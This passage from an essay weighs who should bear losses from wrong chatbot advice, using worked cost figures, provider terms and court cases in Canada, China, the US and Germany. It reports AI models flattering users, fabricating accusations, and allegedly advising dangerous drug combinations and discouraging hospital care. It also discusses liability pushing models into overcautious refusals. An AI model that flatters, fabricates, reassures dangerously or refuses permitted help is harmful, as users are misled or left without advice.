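which is above zero when s is more than about 7%. The patient's answers go unchecked because checking costs too much, but the pharmacist's count too if the pharmacist is busy or sees no reason for doubt. In the Pew browsing study, people clicked a link in an AI summary on only 1% of visits, so the real share of unchecked answers is probably far above 7%.

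These figures are invented, and others would give a different result. At $70 an answer, the improvement wouldn't be worth making for anyone. The calculation also ignores how much more a $2,000 loss harms some users than others.

### Facts that only the user knows

The result reverses when the danger depends on something the provider doesn't know. Suppose someone with back pain asks which painkiller to buy, and the model suggests ibuprofen. That is reasonable advice for most people, but this user is allergic to ibuprofen. The provider couldn't have prevented the harm by spending more to make the model's medical facts more accurate, because the facts weren't wrong. The user could have prevented it by mentioning the allergy.

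But the user also has to know that the allergy matters. Someone who reacts badly to aspirin may not realise that ibuprofen can cause the same reaction, while the model may have that information. The easiest precaution is therefore for the model to ask about allergies before answering. The provider can arrange this, and it takes the user only a few seconds to reply.

The same applies to a user's country. Wang and Suresh cite a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI-generated tax guidance that applied American rules to their clients. They recommend that a model ask for the user's location or state which country its answer covers. Either would make the mistake easy for the user to spot. The case for putting the loss on the user is much stronger if the model asked and the user ignored the question or answered it falsely.

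### The case for each bearer

Users decide which tool to use, what to tell it and whether to act on the reply. They know their own allergies, debts and tolerance for risk, and no one else can weigh these as easily. There is also a moral argument that an adult who knowingly uses a fallible tool has accepted its risks and shouldn't expect others to bear them. This argument is good for a pharmacist who can judge the tool's advice about drugs, but weaker for someone who can't tell how fallible the tool is, or who uses it because the alternative is no advice at all. A user who mistakes a chatbot's agreement for independent confirmation hasn't knowingly accepted the risk of flattery.

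Providers control the training data, the rewards and how readily the model guesses, and they can fix an error once for everybody. Suppose a change to training costs $10 million and prevents one $2,000 loss in every thousand answers. It saves an average of $2 an answer, so it pays for itself after 5 million answers. No individual user could justify spending anywhere near that much. Providers can also look for the same mistake across millions of conversations, while a user who receives a wrong dose sees only one reply, which looks fine. Sycophancy increases the providers' advantage because users have little reason to check a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI, by contrast, was able to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days.

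Providers can also spread losses. A $2,000 loss that falls on one user in fifty could push that person into debt, but the same losses come to $40 an answer if the provider spreads them across all its users. Many people would also think it fair for a company that profits from giving advice to pay for the harm the advice does. But a general-purpose provider often doesn't know who is asking.

A deployer is often well placed to check the advice, because it has chosen the use. An airline knows that people will ask its support chatbot about refunds and has the correct policy on file, so it can compare the chatbot's answers with the policy at almost no cost. It can also restrict the chatbot to a few topics or send difficult cases to staff, and it keeps the savings from employing fewer people on the phones. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's provider never sees the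 conversations. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the business customer "solely responsible" for evaluating output, with human review where appropriate. That is sensible for a refund policy, but a small clinic that buys a chatbot for its patients can't inspect how the developer trained the model and may have no way to estimate how often it misses an emergency.

Regulators can run tests that individual users can't. A tester needs about 3,000 answers, and someone qualified to grade them, to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in a thousand answers. Everyone benefits from the result, whether or not they helped pay for it, so no single user has much reason to fund the test. A regulator can also demand records that a company wouldn't publish, and it can act before anyone is harmed. But it can't check each answer a patient receives, and finding a fault in a model doesn't in itself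 compensate the people the fault has already hurt.

### What warnings do

Providers' terms assign most of the checking to users. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, require users to check output for accuracy and forbid them to rely on it as their only source of facts or in place of professional advice. Users accept the output at their "sole risk". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy". Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* advises against relying on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice.

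In its Copilot terms, Microsoft (2025) goes further, describing the assistant as "for entertainment purposes only" and warning users not to rely on it for important advice. After people ridiculed the wording, Microsoft confirmed that it needed updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes*.

These instructions can conflict with what the companies sell. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health to the public, but its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) set several companies' disclaimers beside their product descriptions. Microsoft compared the new Bing to a research assistant and a personal planner, but warned users to double-check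 the facts before making decisions. Google offered a button for double-checking Gemini's replies, but cautioned that the button could also make mistakes, including by pointing to web pages that contradicted the reply.

A user who followed Anthropic's instruction exactly would confirm every answer independently, and would then have much less reason to ask Claude. Users cannot follow the instruction at all for advice they have no way to check. In the worked example, a patient who followed it would spend $150 to save $90.

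A warning is informative if it helps users decide what to check. "Check important information" does this for people who don't know that chatbots make things up. Once they know this, the warning adds little, because it appears under both right and wrong answers.

The provider could instead attach a warning to only one answer in five, chosen so that those answers contain 80% of the errors. With an overall error rate of 5%, a flagged answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one a 1.25% chance. Checking a flagged answer saves an average of $360 (20% × $2,000 × 90%), so the $150 appointment is worth paying for. Checking an unflagged answer saves only $22.50, so the patient can reasonably skip it. The warning makes some answers worth checking that weren't before, even though the answers are no more accurate. This works only if the provider can tell which answers are doubtful, and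 the confidence that chatbots report today is often a poor guide.

Other clauses shift losses to users without giving them any information about the answers. OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe limit its total liability to $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's limit is $100 or six months' fees, and its users also agree to cover the company's losses from claims arising from their use. OpenAI requires individual arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions, but users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, and small claims can still go to court.

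Such a cap also weakens the provider's reason to improve the model. With liability limited to $100, cutting the error rate from 5% to 2% saves the provider at most $3 an answer, so it won't spend $10 an answer to make that improvement. If the user had paid $240 in fees over the year, the saving would be $7.20, still less than $10. The terms acknowledge that the law in some places overrides these limits.

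OpenAI's two sets of consumer terms show that a company can warn users without making them bear the whole loss. Its *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, contain almost the same accuracy warning as its other consumer terms. But OpenAI also promises these users "reasonable skill and care", accepts responsibility for some foreseeable losses and lets them sue in their local courts. Under the European terms, the $100 cap applies only to business use. Users in the United States therefore have much less protection if they check an answer and miss an error.

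OpenAI's terms do commit it to covering certain business customers against claims that ChatGPT's output infringed someone's intellectual property. The promise has many exceptions and doesn't cover output that is only false. Individuals who ask about headaches don't negotiate their contracts, but large customers can, and they plausibly insist on this protection because a copyright claim could stop them from using the product at all.

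### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues want the law to require more than disclaimers, which they consider easy to miss. They worry less about obvious hallucinations than about "careless speech", their term for subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers delivered in a confident tone. These can convince experts as well as laypeople, and the damage to science, education and public knowledge builds up slowly.

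They looked for an existing duty to tell the truth in European human rights law and in EU rules on products, platforms and AI. They found only limited duties, mostly for particular sectors, professions and state institutions, so they propose a new one for providers of general-purpose models and of commercial products built on them. Providers would have to reduce careless speech, align their models with the truth through open and democratic processes, and draw on a more representative range of sources. The University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024) lists practical requirements, including being open about training data and limitations, explaining how the company fine-tunes its models, and building fact-checking and confidence scores into answers.

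The economic case for such a duty is strongest where each person's loss is small. If an oversimplified answer costs a million people $1 each, the total loss is $1 million, but none of them will spend $5 to check the answer, and none will sue. Schäfer and Schönenberger list dispersed damage among the reasons injurers take too little care, because victims have little incentive to sue. Private lawsuits would do little about this harm, so a regulator would have to enforce the duty.

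The difficulty is deciding what counts as true. Participants in a discussion recorded in *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024) generally preferred rules for specific sectors and risks to a broad obligation of truthfulness. They expected serious First Amendment challenges to any US law that dictated standards or sources for correcting misinformation. Wachter and colleagues call for both alignment with the truth and a plurality of sources, but these aims can conflict. When reputable sources disagree about a treatment, a model that reports them all may leave the patient no better able to choose. A rule that an assistant must give the correct filing deadline or maximum dose avoids most of these problems, because an authority already publishes the answer.

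Other critics doubt that the law needs a new duty. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing law can deal with defamation by language models, since it doesn't matter whether a false accusation comes from a person's mental slip or a carelessly designed machine. That is persuasive for defamation, which protects the person the falsehood is about, but it doesn't settle what a provider owes a user who takes the wrong tablet.

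For those users, the legal scholar Jane Bambauer starts from a more sceptical position. She argues, as James (2023) summarises in *Negligent AI Speech*, that courts should first presume that AI output creates the same duties as Google search results or mass media products. In the US those duties are light. According to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), a long line of cases rejects liability for careless misstatements in publications, which Bambauer explains by the fact that publishers have no general duty to give strangers accurate information.

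A chatbot's reply to "What are the symptoms of gallstones?" resembles an encyclopedia entry, written for a general reader. A reply to someone who has described their own pain and asked whether to go to hospital is closer to a consultation, because the provider's system composed it for that person using details they supplied. A search engine, by contrast, mainly directs people to what others have written. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants US courts to hold the companies responsible for the harm their chatbots cause. A middle course would be to impose a heavier duty when the model gives personal advice than when it provides general information.

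### Paying for an unavoidable error

Some people object that a provider shouldn't pay for an error it couldn't have avoided. Models differ in how often they guess, which suggests that providers can avoid many errors, but no one expects a useful general assistant to make none. It would be harsh to blame a company for the errors it can't prevent.

The objection assumes that liability depends on fault, as it does under a negligence rule. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence in 1947. An injurer is negligent if

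B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. Economists usually apply it to one extra precaution at a time and compare its cost with the loss it would prevent. In the worked example, the $10 improvement prevents $60 of expected loss, so a provider that skips it is negligent. Suppose the next improvement would cost $30 an answer and halve the remaining errors, which would save $20. A provider that skips this one isn't negligent, and the expected loss of $40 that remains is unavoidable at any sensible cost.

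When neither the provider nor the user is at fault, a negligence rule leaves the user to bear that $40 loss. Under strict liability, the provider pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. This treats the loss as one of the costs of supplying advice, like electricity, and doesn't imply that the provider was to blame.

Negligence and strict liability both give a provider reason to make the $10 improvement and skip the $30 one, if courts measure care and losses correctly. They differ in whether the provider has reason to answer at all. Suppose users value an answer to some type of question at $45 and pay that much, unaware of the risk. The provider spends $10 on care, and an expected loss of $40 remains, so each answer costs $50 and is worth $45. Under negligence, users bear the remaining loss, so the provider makes $35 on each answer and keeps answering. Under strict liability, the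 provider bears it, loses $5 on each answer and stops. Abstaining prevents even the errors that reasonable care cannot.

Users who understood the risk would pay at most $5 for such an answer, so the provider would stop giving such answers even if the law didn't require it to. The choice of legal rule therefore matters most when users can't judge the advice, and people who ask chatbots for advice usually can't.

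Strict liability is also easier to apply in one respect, because a court doesn't have to decide how much care a company should have taken in training a neural network, which the company knows far more about than the court or the user. But the user still has to show that the advice caused the loss, and often can't. If only one injured user in ten discovers the error and claims, the $10 improvement saves the provider only $6 in compensation, so the provider won't make it. Damages would have to be ten times the loss to restore the incentive, under the rule Schäfer and Schönenberger give for punitive damages. Few courts would be comfortable awarding that much against a company that had done nothing wrong.

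A user who is certain of compensation has less reason to be careful. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, which relieves the provider if the user didn't take reasonable care. Hand's formula can also be applied to users, and the result varies between them. If a check is worth $90, a pharmacist who can do it for $5 is negligent to skip it, but a patient who would have to spend $150 is not. Terms that require everyone to verify everything don't account for this difference, so a court that treated them as the standard of care would leave the loss with the people least able to prevent it.

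### Whether liability would cut off people with no other adviser

A more serious objection to provider liability is that models would start to refuse. A liable provider pays for its wrong answers but receives only part of the benefit of its right ones. Suppose an answer is worth $70 to a poor patient who has nowhere else to ask. It costs the provider $10 to produce and carries an expected loss of $40 from possible errors, so the patient and the provider together gain $20. But the provider earns only $25 from the answer because the patient can't pay more. Under strict liability it would lose $25 each time, so it would refuse, and the patient would go without useful advice. A richer user could pay $55 and still get an answer.

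This has some precedent in the US, where Schäfer and Schönenberger report that manufacturers paid very high premiums for product liability insurance and many left the market. Anthropic states in its terms that it would not offer its services on those terms without the limits on liability. Models might also refuse the wrong people, as when an older Claude model refused less educated foreign users more often than others.

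The objection is much weaker against a negligence rule. A provider that spends the $10 isn't liable, keeps $15 of its $25 and has no reason to refuse. Negligence could still cause refusals if companies couldn't predict what courts would consider reasonable, but a published standard would reduce that risk. OpenAI's European terms also count against the strongest version of the objection, because the company accepts more responsibility for consumers' losses in Europe than in the US and still offers ChatGPT there. The terms don't show how OpenAI would respond to strict liability, or whether ChatGPT already answers some questions more cautiously in Europe.

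Compensation could also take account of what the user would have done without the advice. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone to wait, and that person would have waited anyway because they couldn't afford a doctor, the advice caused no extra loss. A provider that paid only for the extra loss would have less reason to refuse people with few alternatives, but these people would also receive the least compensation.

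A provider can also reduce its liability without making the model refuse. The model can ask about the allergy, name the country its answer covers, or tell the user which symptom means they should go to hospital. For a patient with no other adviser, any of these is more useful than a refusal, and a provider that had to pay for errors would have a reason to build them in. It would have a stronger reason if it also faced some penalty for refusing, since a rule that penalises only wrong answers makes refusal the safest option for the provider.

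## How courts have divided responsibility

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a patient that the local pharmacy sells counterfeit tablets. The patient stops taking the tablets and falls ill, but also repeats the story to neighbours, and the pharmacy loses customers. The patient would claim to have relied on bad advice, while the pharmacy would claim that a company spread a falsehood about it. The pharmacy never used the chatbot, so it had no chance to read the warnings or check the answer.

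A court needs different facts to decide each claim. On the patient's claim, it will usually ask whether the company owed a duty of care, whether trusting the answer was reasonable and whether the advice caused the illness. On the pharmacy's claim, it will ask whether the statement counts as the company's own, whether readers took it as fact and often whether the company was careless. A warning might defeat the patient's claim but not the pharmacy's, because the neighbours who heard the story never saw the warning. If the court held the company responsible for the accusation, the patient would still have to prove the rest of their claim to get compensation.

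Courts have decided only a few cases of either kind, nearly all of them at the lowest level. (They have also penalised lawyers for filing citations that a chatbot invented, but those penalties enforce professional duties.)

### A refund rule that Air Canada's chatbot got wrong

The best-known win for a user, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a few hundred dollars and was decided by British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page on the site, which stated that the airline didn't accept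 applications after travel.

Moffatt paid full price for flights in both directions and applied for the refund six days after the first booking. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada didn't refund the difference. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

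The airline's better argument was that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link. This argument is strong if the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most easily, since following the link took one click. Rivers replied that Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. This is a good reply, because a customer who found the contradiction would still have had to ask the airline which rule was right. Moffatt had phoned Air Canada the same day to ask how big the discount was, and there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned when to apply.

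Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The award was C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The sums in the decision contain two slips of C$10, so by its own figures Moffatt should have received C$20 more.)

The decision is a weak precedent. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, and Air Canada lost partly because it brought little evidence. It relied on terms in its tariff but didn't provide a copy of them. The decision doesn't mention any warning beside the chatbot, so we can't tell from it what a warning would have changed. In a mailing-list thread the week after the decision (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*; Daly, 2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called the decision low-level and its analysis superficial.

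Moffatt v. Air Canada may not be a case about hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt's conversation was nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may well have been an older kind that returns prepared text. If so, someone at the airline probably wrote the wrong rule or forgot to update it. The case is better authority for the narrower point that a deployer can't deny responsibility for what its support chatbot tells customers about its own terms.

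### An invented campus in Hangzhou

A user of a general-purpose chatbot lost a similar argument in China, as Li (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang was looking up universities for a sibling's college application when the chatbot gave him false information about a campus. When Liang tried to correct it, it kept responding that it was right, which is the reverse of sycophancy. It also produced a promise to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in compensation if its answer was wrong, and a suggestion that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

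The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The court published a summary but not the judgment. The most detailed account in English is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons.

The promise of compensation didn't bind the company. Under Chinese law an AI system can't make a legal commitment of its own, and the court found no evidence that the company had used the chatbot to express an intention to pay. It also held that Liang couldn't reasonably have relied on the promise, because such output is so uncertain. The case differs from Air Canada's, where a similar-sounding argument failed, because people use an airline's support chatbot to find out the airline's terms but don't use a general-purpose chatbot to negotiate with the company that made it.

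The court then had to decide whether Liang needed to prove that the company was at fault. Chinese law holds makers of defective products strictly liable, but the court declined to apply that rule. It classified the chatbot as a service because its output has no stable, inspectable quality standard, and added that strict liability would burden providers and hinder innovation. According to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone, a user therefore has to prove both fault and actual harm. The court's point about quality standards could equally support strict liability, because if nobody can inspect the quality of a chatbot's output, a user will find it very hard to prove that the provider was careless.

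On fault, the court held that Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy but don't require every answer to be right. It thought the company could not technically review the accuracy of every answer on every subject users might raise. The company had to tell users about the chatbot's limits, and it had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places on the screen. It also had to use industry-standard safeguards so that the service was as reliable as the market average, and the court accepted the company's evidence that it had done so.

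Users are therefore expected to do some checking once the provider has warned them. A university's location is easy to look up, and Liang spotted the mistake during the conversation and lost nothing by it. The ruling is thus a poor guide to advice that users can't check, and the court set different standards for riskier uses. When a question involves someone's safety or property, the provider must give a conspicuous warning at a suitable time and place. Services in health care, counselling or emotional companionship must also meet stricter technical requirements. It isn't clear which standard applies when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain, and the King & Wood Mallesons lawyers regard the provider's duties in cases of serious harm as an open question.

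### Suits over medical advice from ChatGPT

Users allege that kind of harm in several cases now before American courts. These are still only allegations, and most of the details come from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

Samuel Nelson died on 31 May 2025 after combining alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug. His parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from an advocacy group representing them, alleges that ChatGPT advised Nelson to combine kratom and Xanax, suggested doses and never recommended medical help as his condition worsened. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* reports that the parents are suing for negligence and wrongful death, and that they also argue ChatGPT was defectively designed and OpenAI failed to warn users properly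 and gave medical advice without a license.

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, filed a suit mainly about ChatGPT's reassurance. According to Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, GPT-4o spent weeks attributing the symptoms of blood clots in his lungs to other causes and discouraged him from going to hospital. The complaint alleges that the model's sycophantic tone and appeals to his faith deepened his reliance on it. Winters brings eight claims, including negligence and violations of California's consumer protection and privacy laws.

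David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, filed the third private suit, which CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reported in October. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, instructed him on doses and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor. He went into hospital with mental health problems soon after he started consulting it.

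OpenAI responded to the Winters suit by stating that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care", as The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports. An OpenAI spokesperson told Law360 that Nelson's conversations took place on an outdated version that is no longer available, according to the ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*. Withdrawing that version protects later users but doesn't show that it was safe when Nelson used it.

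The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI also promotes ChatGPT as a source of health information. If so, a court would have to decide whether a user could reasonably believe the promotion over the warning. Neither Moffatt's case nor Liang's raised that conflict.

The suits also differ on what OpenAI owed its users. Nelson's parents want the court to judge ChatGPT as a product, the classification that the Hangzhou court rejected. Winters's lawyers want chatbots held to the standard of a licensed physician, so a court would compare the chatbot's advice with what a competent doctor would have said. The claim about practising medicine without a licence goes further, because a licensing rule applies whether or not the advice is right. If courts accepted it for any personal medical advice, a provider could break the law by correctly telling someone to go to hospital. The safest response for providers would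 be to refuse such questions, which would hurt people who have no doctor to ask.

Winters may find it easier than many users to prove that the advice caused the harm. When a chatbot only tells someone to wait, the company can argue that the user would have waited anyway. But ChatGPT allegedly also recommended resting in a recliner, and FindLaw, a legal information site, reports that one of his doctors is said to have blamed the embolism on this immobility. If so, the advice helped cause the emergency and also delayed treatment for it.

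Both Nelson's parents and Winters want damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health until independent reviewers find it safe. Nelson died more than seven months before OpenAI launched that product, and Winters's complaint concerns GPT-4o, so Nelson's and Winters's conversations are weak evidence about ChatGPT Health. The test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of asthma emergencies is more relevant.

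No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable in these cases. The Nelson and Winters suits are in San Francisco, where one court is also handling a group of earlier suits against OpenAI. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, combined them. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve suits, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks, had used ChatGPT for nearly two years for emails and other work when, he alleges, it drew him into delusions in May 2025. In his complaint, published by Tech Justice Law (2025), his lawyers argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported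 that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

State governments have instead sued mainly over what OpenAI told the public about its product. Florida sued in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims about safety, with a parallel charge of falsely describing ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. The states cite harms such as dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and treat sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. Because the suits focus on OpenAI's public claims, they could address harms too small or too hard to trace for any one user to sue over, though the nine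 state courts may reach different answers.

### A false accusation that the reader doubted

Mark Walters, an American radio host, was in the pharmacy's position. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, a trial court in Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial, as Thyagarajan reports in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

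Warnings mattered more in this case than in any of the others. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as a statement of "actual facts". Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce fiction before and had received OpenAI's general disclaimers. Dori (2025) reports in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* that ChatGPT had also warned Riehl that it couldn't open the link to the complaint and that the complaint postdated its training data. The court therefore expected the reader to check the output, and Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

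Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. The law firm Benesch reads the decision broadly, to mean that OpenAI's disclaimer effectively refuted any claim that a reasonable reader would take the chatbot's output as fact. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if general disclaimers were enough, nobody could win a defamation case over a chatbot's output. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that the court relied heavily on this journalist's own knowledge of ChatGPT, and notes that the court set no general test of what a reasonable AI user would believe.

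The narrower reading is more convincing. The order refers to "a reasonable user like Riehl", and two of the warnings were about the specific answer that turned out to be false. A warning that appears under every answer gives a reader much less reason to doubt a particular one. If the patient in the opening example had never heard of hallucination and believed the story about the pharmacy, the pharmacy would have been harmed, and the court's first reason for ruling against Walters would not apply.

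OpenAI would have won even if Riehl had believed the summary. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would make things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer could be liable for any mistake "no matter the care it took". To show negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters didn't contest this. As a public figure, he also had to meet the stricter American standard of "actual malice", which roughly means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Finally, he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

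Goldman thinks the case was so weak that its lessons are limited. It is poor evidence of how a court would treat Winters or Nelson's parents, because they allege severe harm and don't have to prove damage to anyone's reputation or meet the standard for public figures. But they may face the same demand for evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

### Google's summaries in the German courts

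A year later, a German court refused to put the burden of checking on readers. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google shows above its search results. When people searched for either of two related Munich publishers with words such as "scam", the summary said the companies were known for dubious business practices and subscription traps. The model had confused them with other firms, and none of the linked pages made the connection. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court granted the publishers an injunction (case 26 O 869/26). TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains the court's reasoning.

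Google's liability depended largely on whose statement the AI summary was. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had held in 2018 that a search engine is normally liable for the pages it lists only after someone reports an obvious violation. It had applied a similar rule to Google's autocomplete suggestions in 2013. Google wanted the same treatment for AI Overviews. Under that rule, victims have to discover a falsehood and report it before the search engine has to act.

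The Munich court held that the earlier rule didn't apply, because the summary was Google's own statement. The summary evaluated its sources "in its own words and according to its own structure", opened by confirming the suspicion in the search, and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google had chosen to offer the feature and controlled the system that produced it. The court also rejected the idea that checking was impractical. A search engine can't vet every page on the web, but Google can at least compare a summary with the few pages it draws on. People can also use a search engine without AI Overviews, so the web would remain usable if Google had to be more careful with them.

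Google argued that readers could follow the links and that people know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the summary made sense by itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court compared the summary to a newspaper teaser, since a publisher is liable for a misleading teaser even if the full article corrects it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone regarded it as unreliable.

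The Pew browsing study supports the court, since users hardly ever clicked the links in these summaries. Checking the links might not help much anyway. The Decoder cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi, which found that 91% of AI Overviews' answers were correct, but that the linked sources didn't support 56% of those. A careful reader who followed the links could therefore confirm only about 40 of every 100 answers, and about 51 more would be correct but impossible to confirm that way.

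The ruling doesn't settle what effect warnings have. AI Overviews now end with a line in small grey type saying that AI responses may include mistakes, but TCI Law couldn't tell from the judgment whether that line was there when the false summaries appeared. TCI Law suggests that a prominent notice at the top might change the result, but doubts that the present one would. It also suggests that people who get an AI summary from an ordinary search may be less alert to errors than people who choose to open a chatbot. That would help reconcile the ruling with the one in Georgia, where Riehl had chosen to use ChatGPT and knew it made mistakes.

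The publishers won an order forbidding Google to repeat most of the claims, but they received no damages in these proceedings. Google has to pay 80% of the legal costs. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* reports that the court declined to limit the order to Germany. The decision is provisional. It comes from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings, and a full trial could reach a different result. Google had a month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court. In June it told The Decoder that it was reviewing the decision, which was "not yet final", and repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify". TCI Law reports that it is not known whether Google appealed.

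Vetrugno describes three other German decisions as pointing the same way:

| Court | Date and case number | Ground of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt Regional Court | 10 September 2025, 2-06 O 271/25 | Competition law, with liability accepted in principle |
| Hamburg Regional Court | 23 September 2025, 324 O 461/25 | Personality rights, over a chatbot's fabrication |
| Hamm Higher Regional Court | 12 May 2026, 4 UKl 3/25 | Unfair-competition law |

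He calls this convergence, which is partly fair, since all three accept that a company can be liable for what its system generates. But only the Hamburg decision rests on the same kind of right as the Munich one. The Frankfurt court also accepted liability only in principle, which commits it to less than an order against a particular company would. The Hamm decision may matter most, because that court ranks above the others and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. A ruling there would carry far more weight than any decision so far, but it would concern unfair competition and might not settle what a company owes someone whose reputation its system has damaged.

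None of this gives a user who followed bad advice a legal claim. The Munich ruling would help such a user rebut a company that disowned its chatbot's output, as Air Canada did, but the user would still have to establish a duty of care, reasonable reliance and a loss.

The interests of the two groups can conflict. TCI Law observes that Google would be legally safest if it stopped its AI from saying anything negative about a company. Someone who pasted in a suspicious email and asked whether it was a scam would then get no useful answer. In the opening example, a chatbot that never mentioned counterfeit tablets would protect an honest pharmacy but fail to warn the customers of a dishonest one.

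### Whether unavoidable errors excuse the provider

Providers can argue that no one knows how to build a useful general chatbot that never states a falsehood, so a court shouldn't blame them when theirs does. Courts treated that argument very differently in the four main decisions.

| Decision | Who the court expected to check | Effect of the argument that errors are unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt (Canada) | The airline | Not considered |
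| Liang (China) | The user, after suitable warnings | Excused the provider, which had taken the usual precautions |
| Walters (US) | The journalist | Knowing that errors will occur is not negligence by itself |
| Munich publishers (Germany) | Google | No defence to an order to stop |

The German and Chinese results are fairly easy to reconcile because the claimants sought different remedies. German law lets a company stop the spread of a false statement about it without proving that anyone was careless. It makes sense to order Google to stop repeating a falsehood even if nobody was at fault when it first appeared. Liang sought compensation, for which the Chinese court required fault. If the Munich publishers sued for damages, they would generally have to prove fault too, and Google could argue that it had taken reasonable care. The German ruling therefore doesn't make Google pay for every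 error its model can't avoid.

The argument that some errors are unavoidable is also weaker than it sounds when fault matters, because the particular error may have been avoidable. The Hangzhou court was probably right that nobody can review every answer on every subject, but a summary of five web pages is far easier to check than an answer drawn from all the training text, and the Munich court relied on that difference. The consistency check on SimpleQA prevented many wrong answers, though it lost some correct ones. Walters offered no evidence of this kind. A future claimant would need to show that the precaution was available at the time, would have caught the error in question and was worth its cost.

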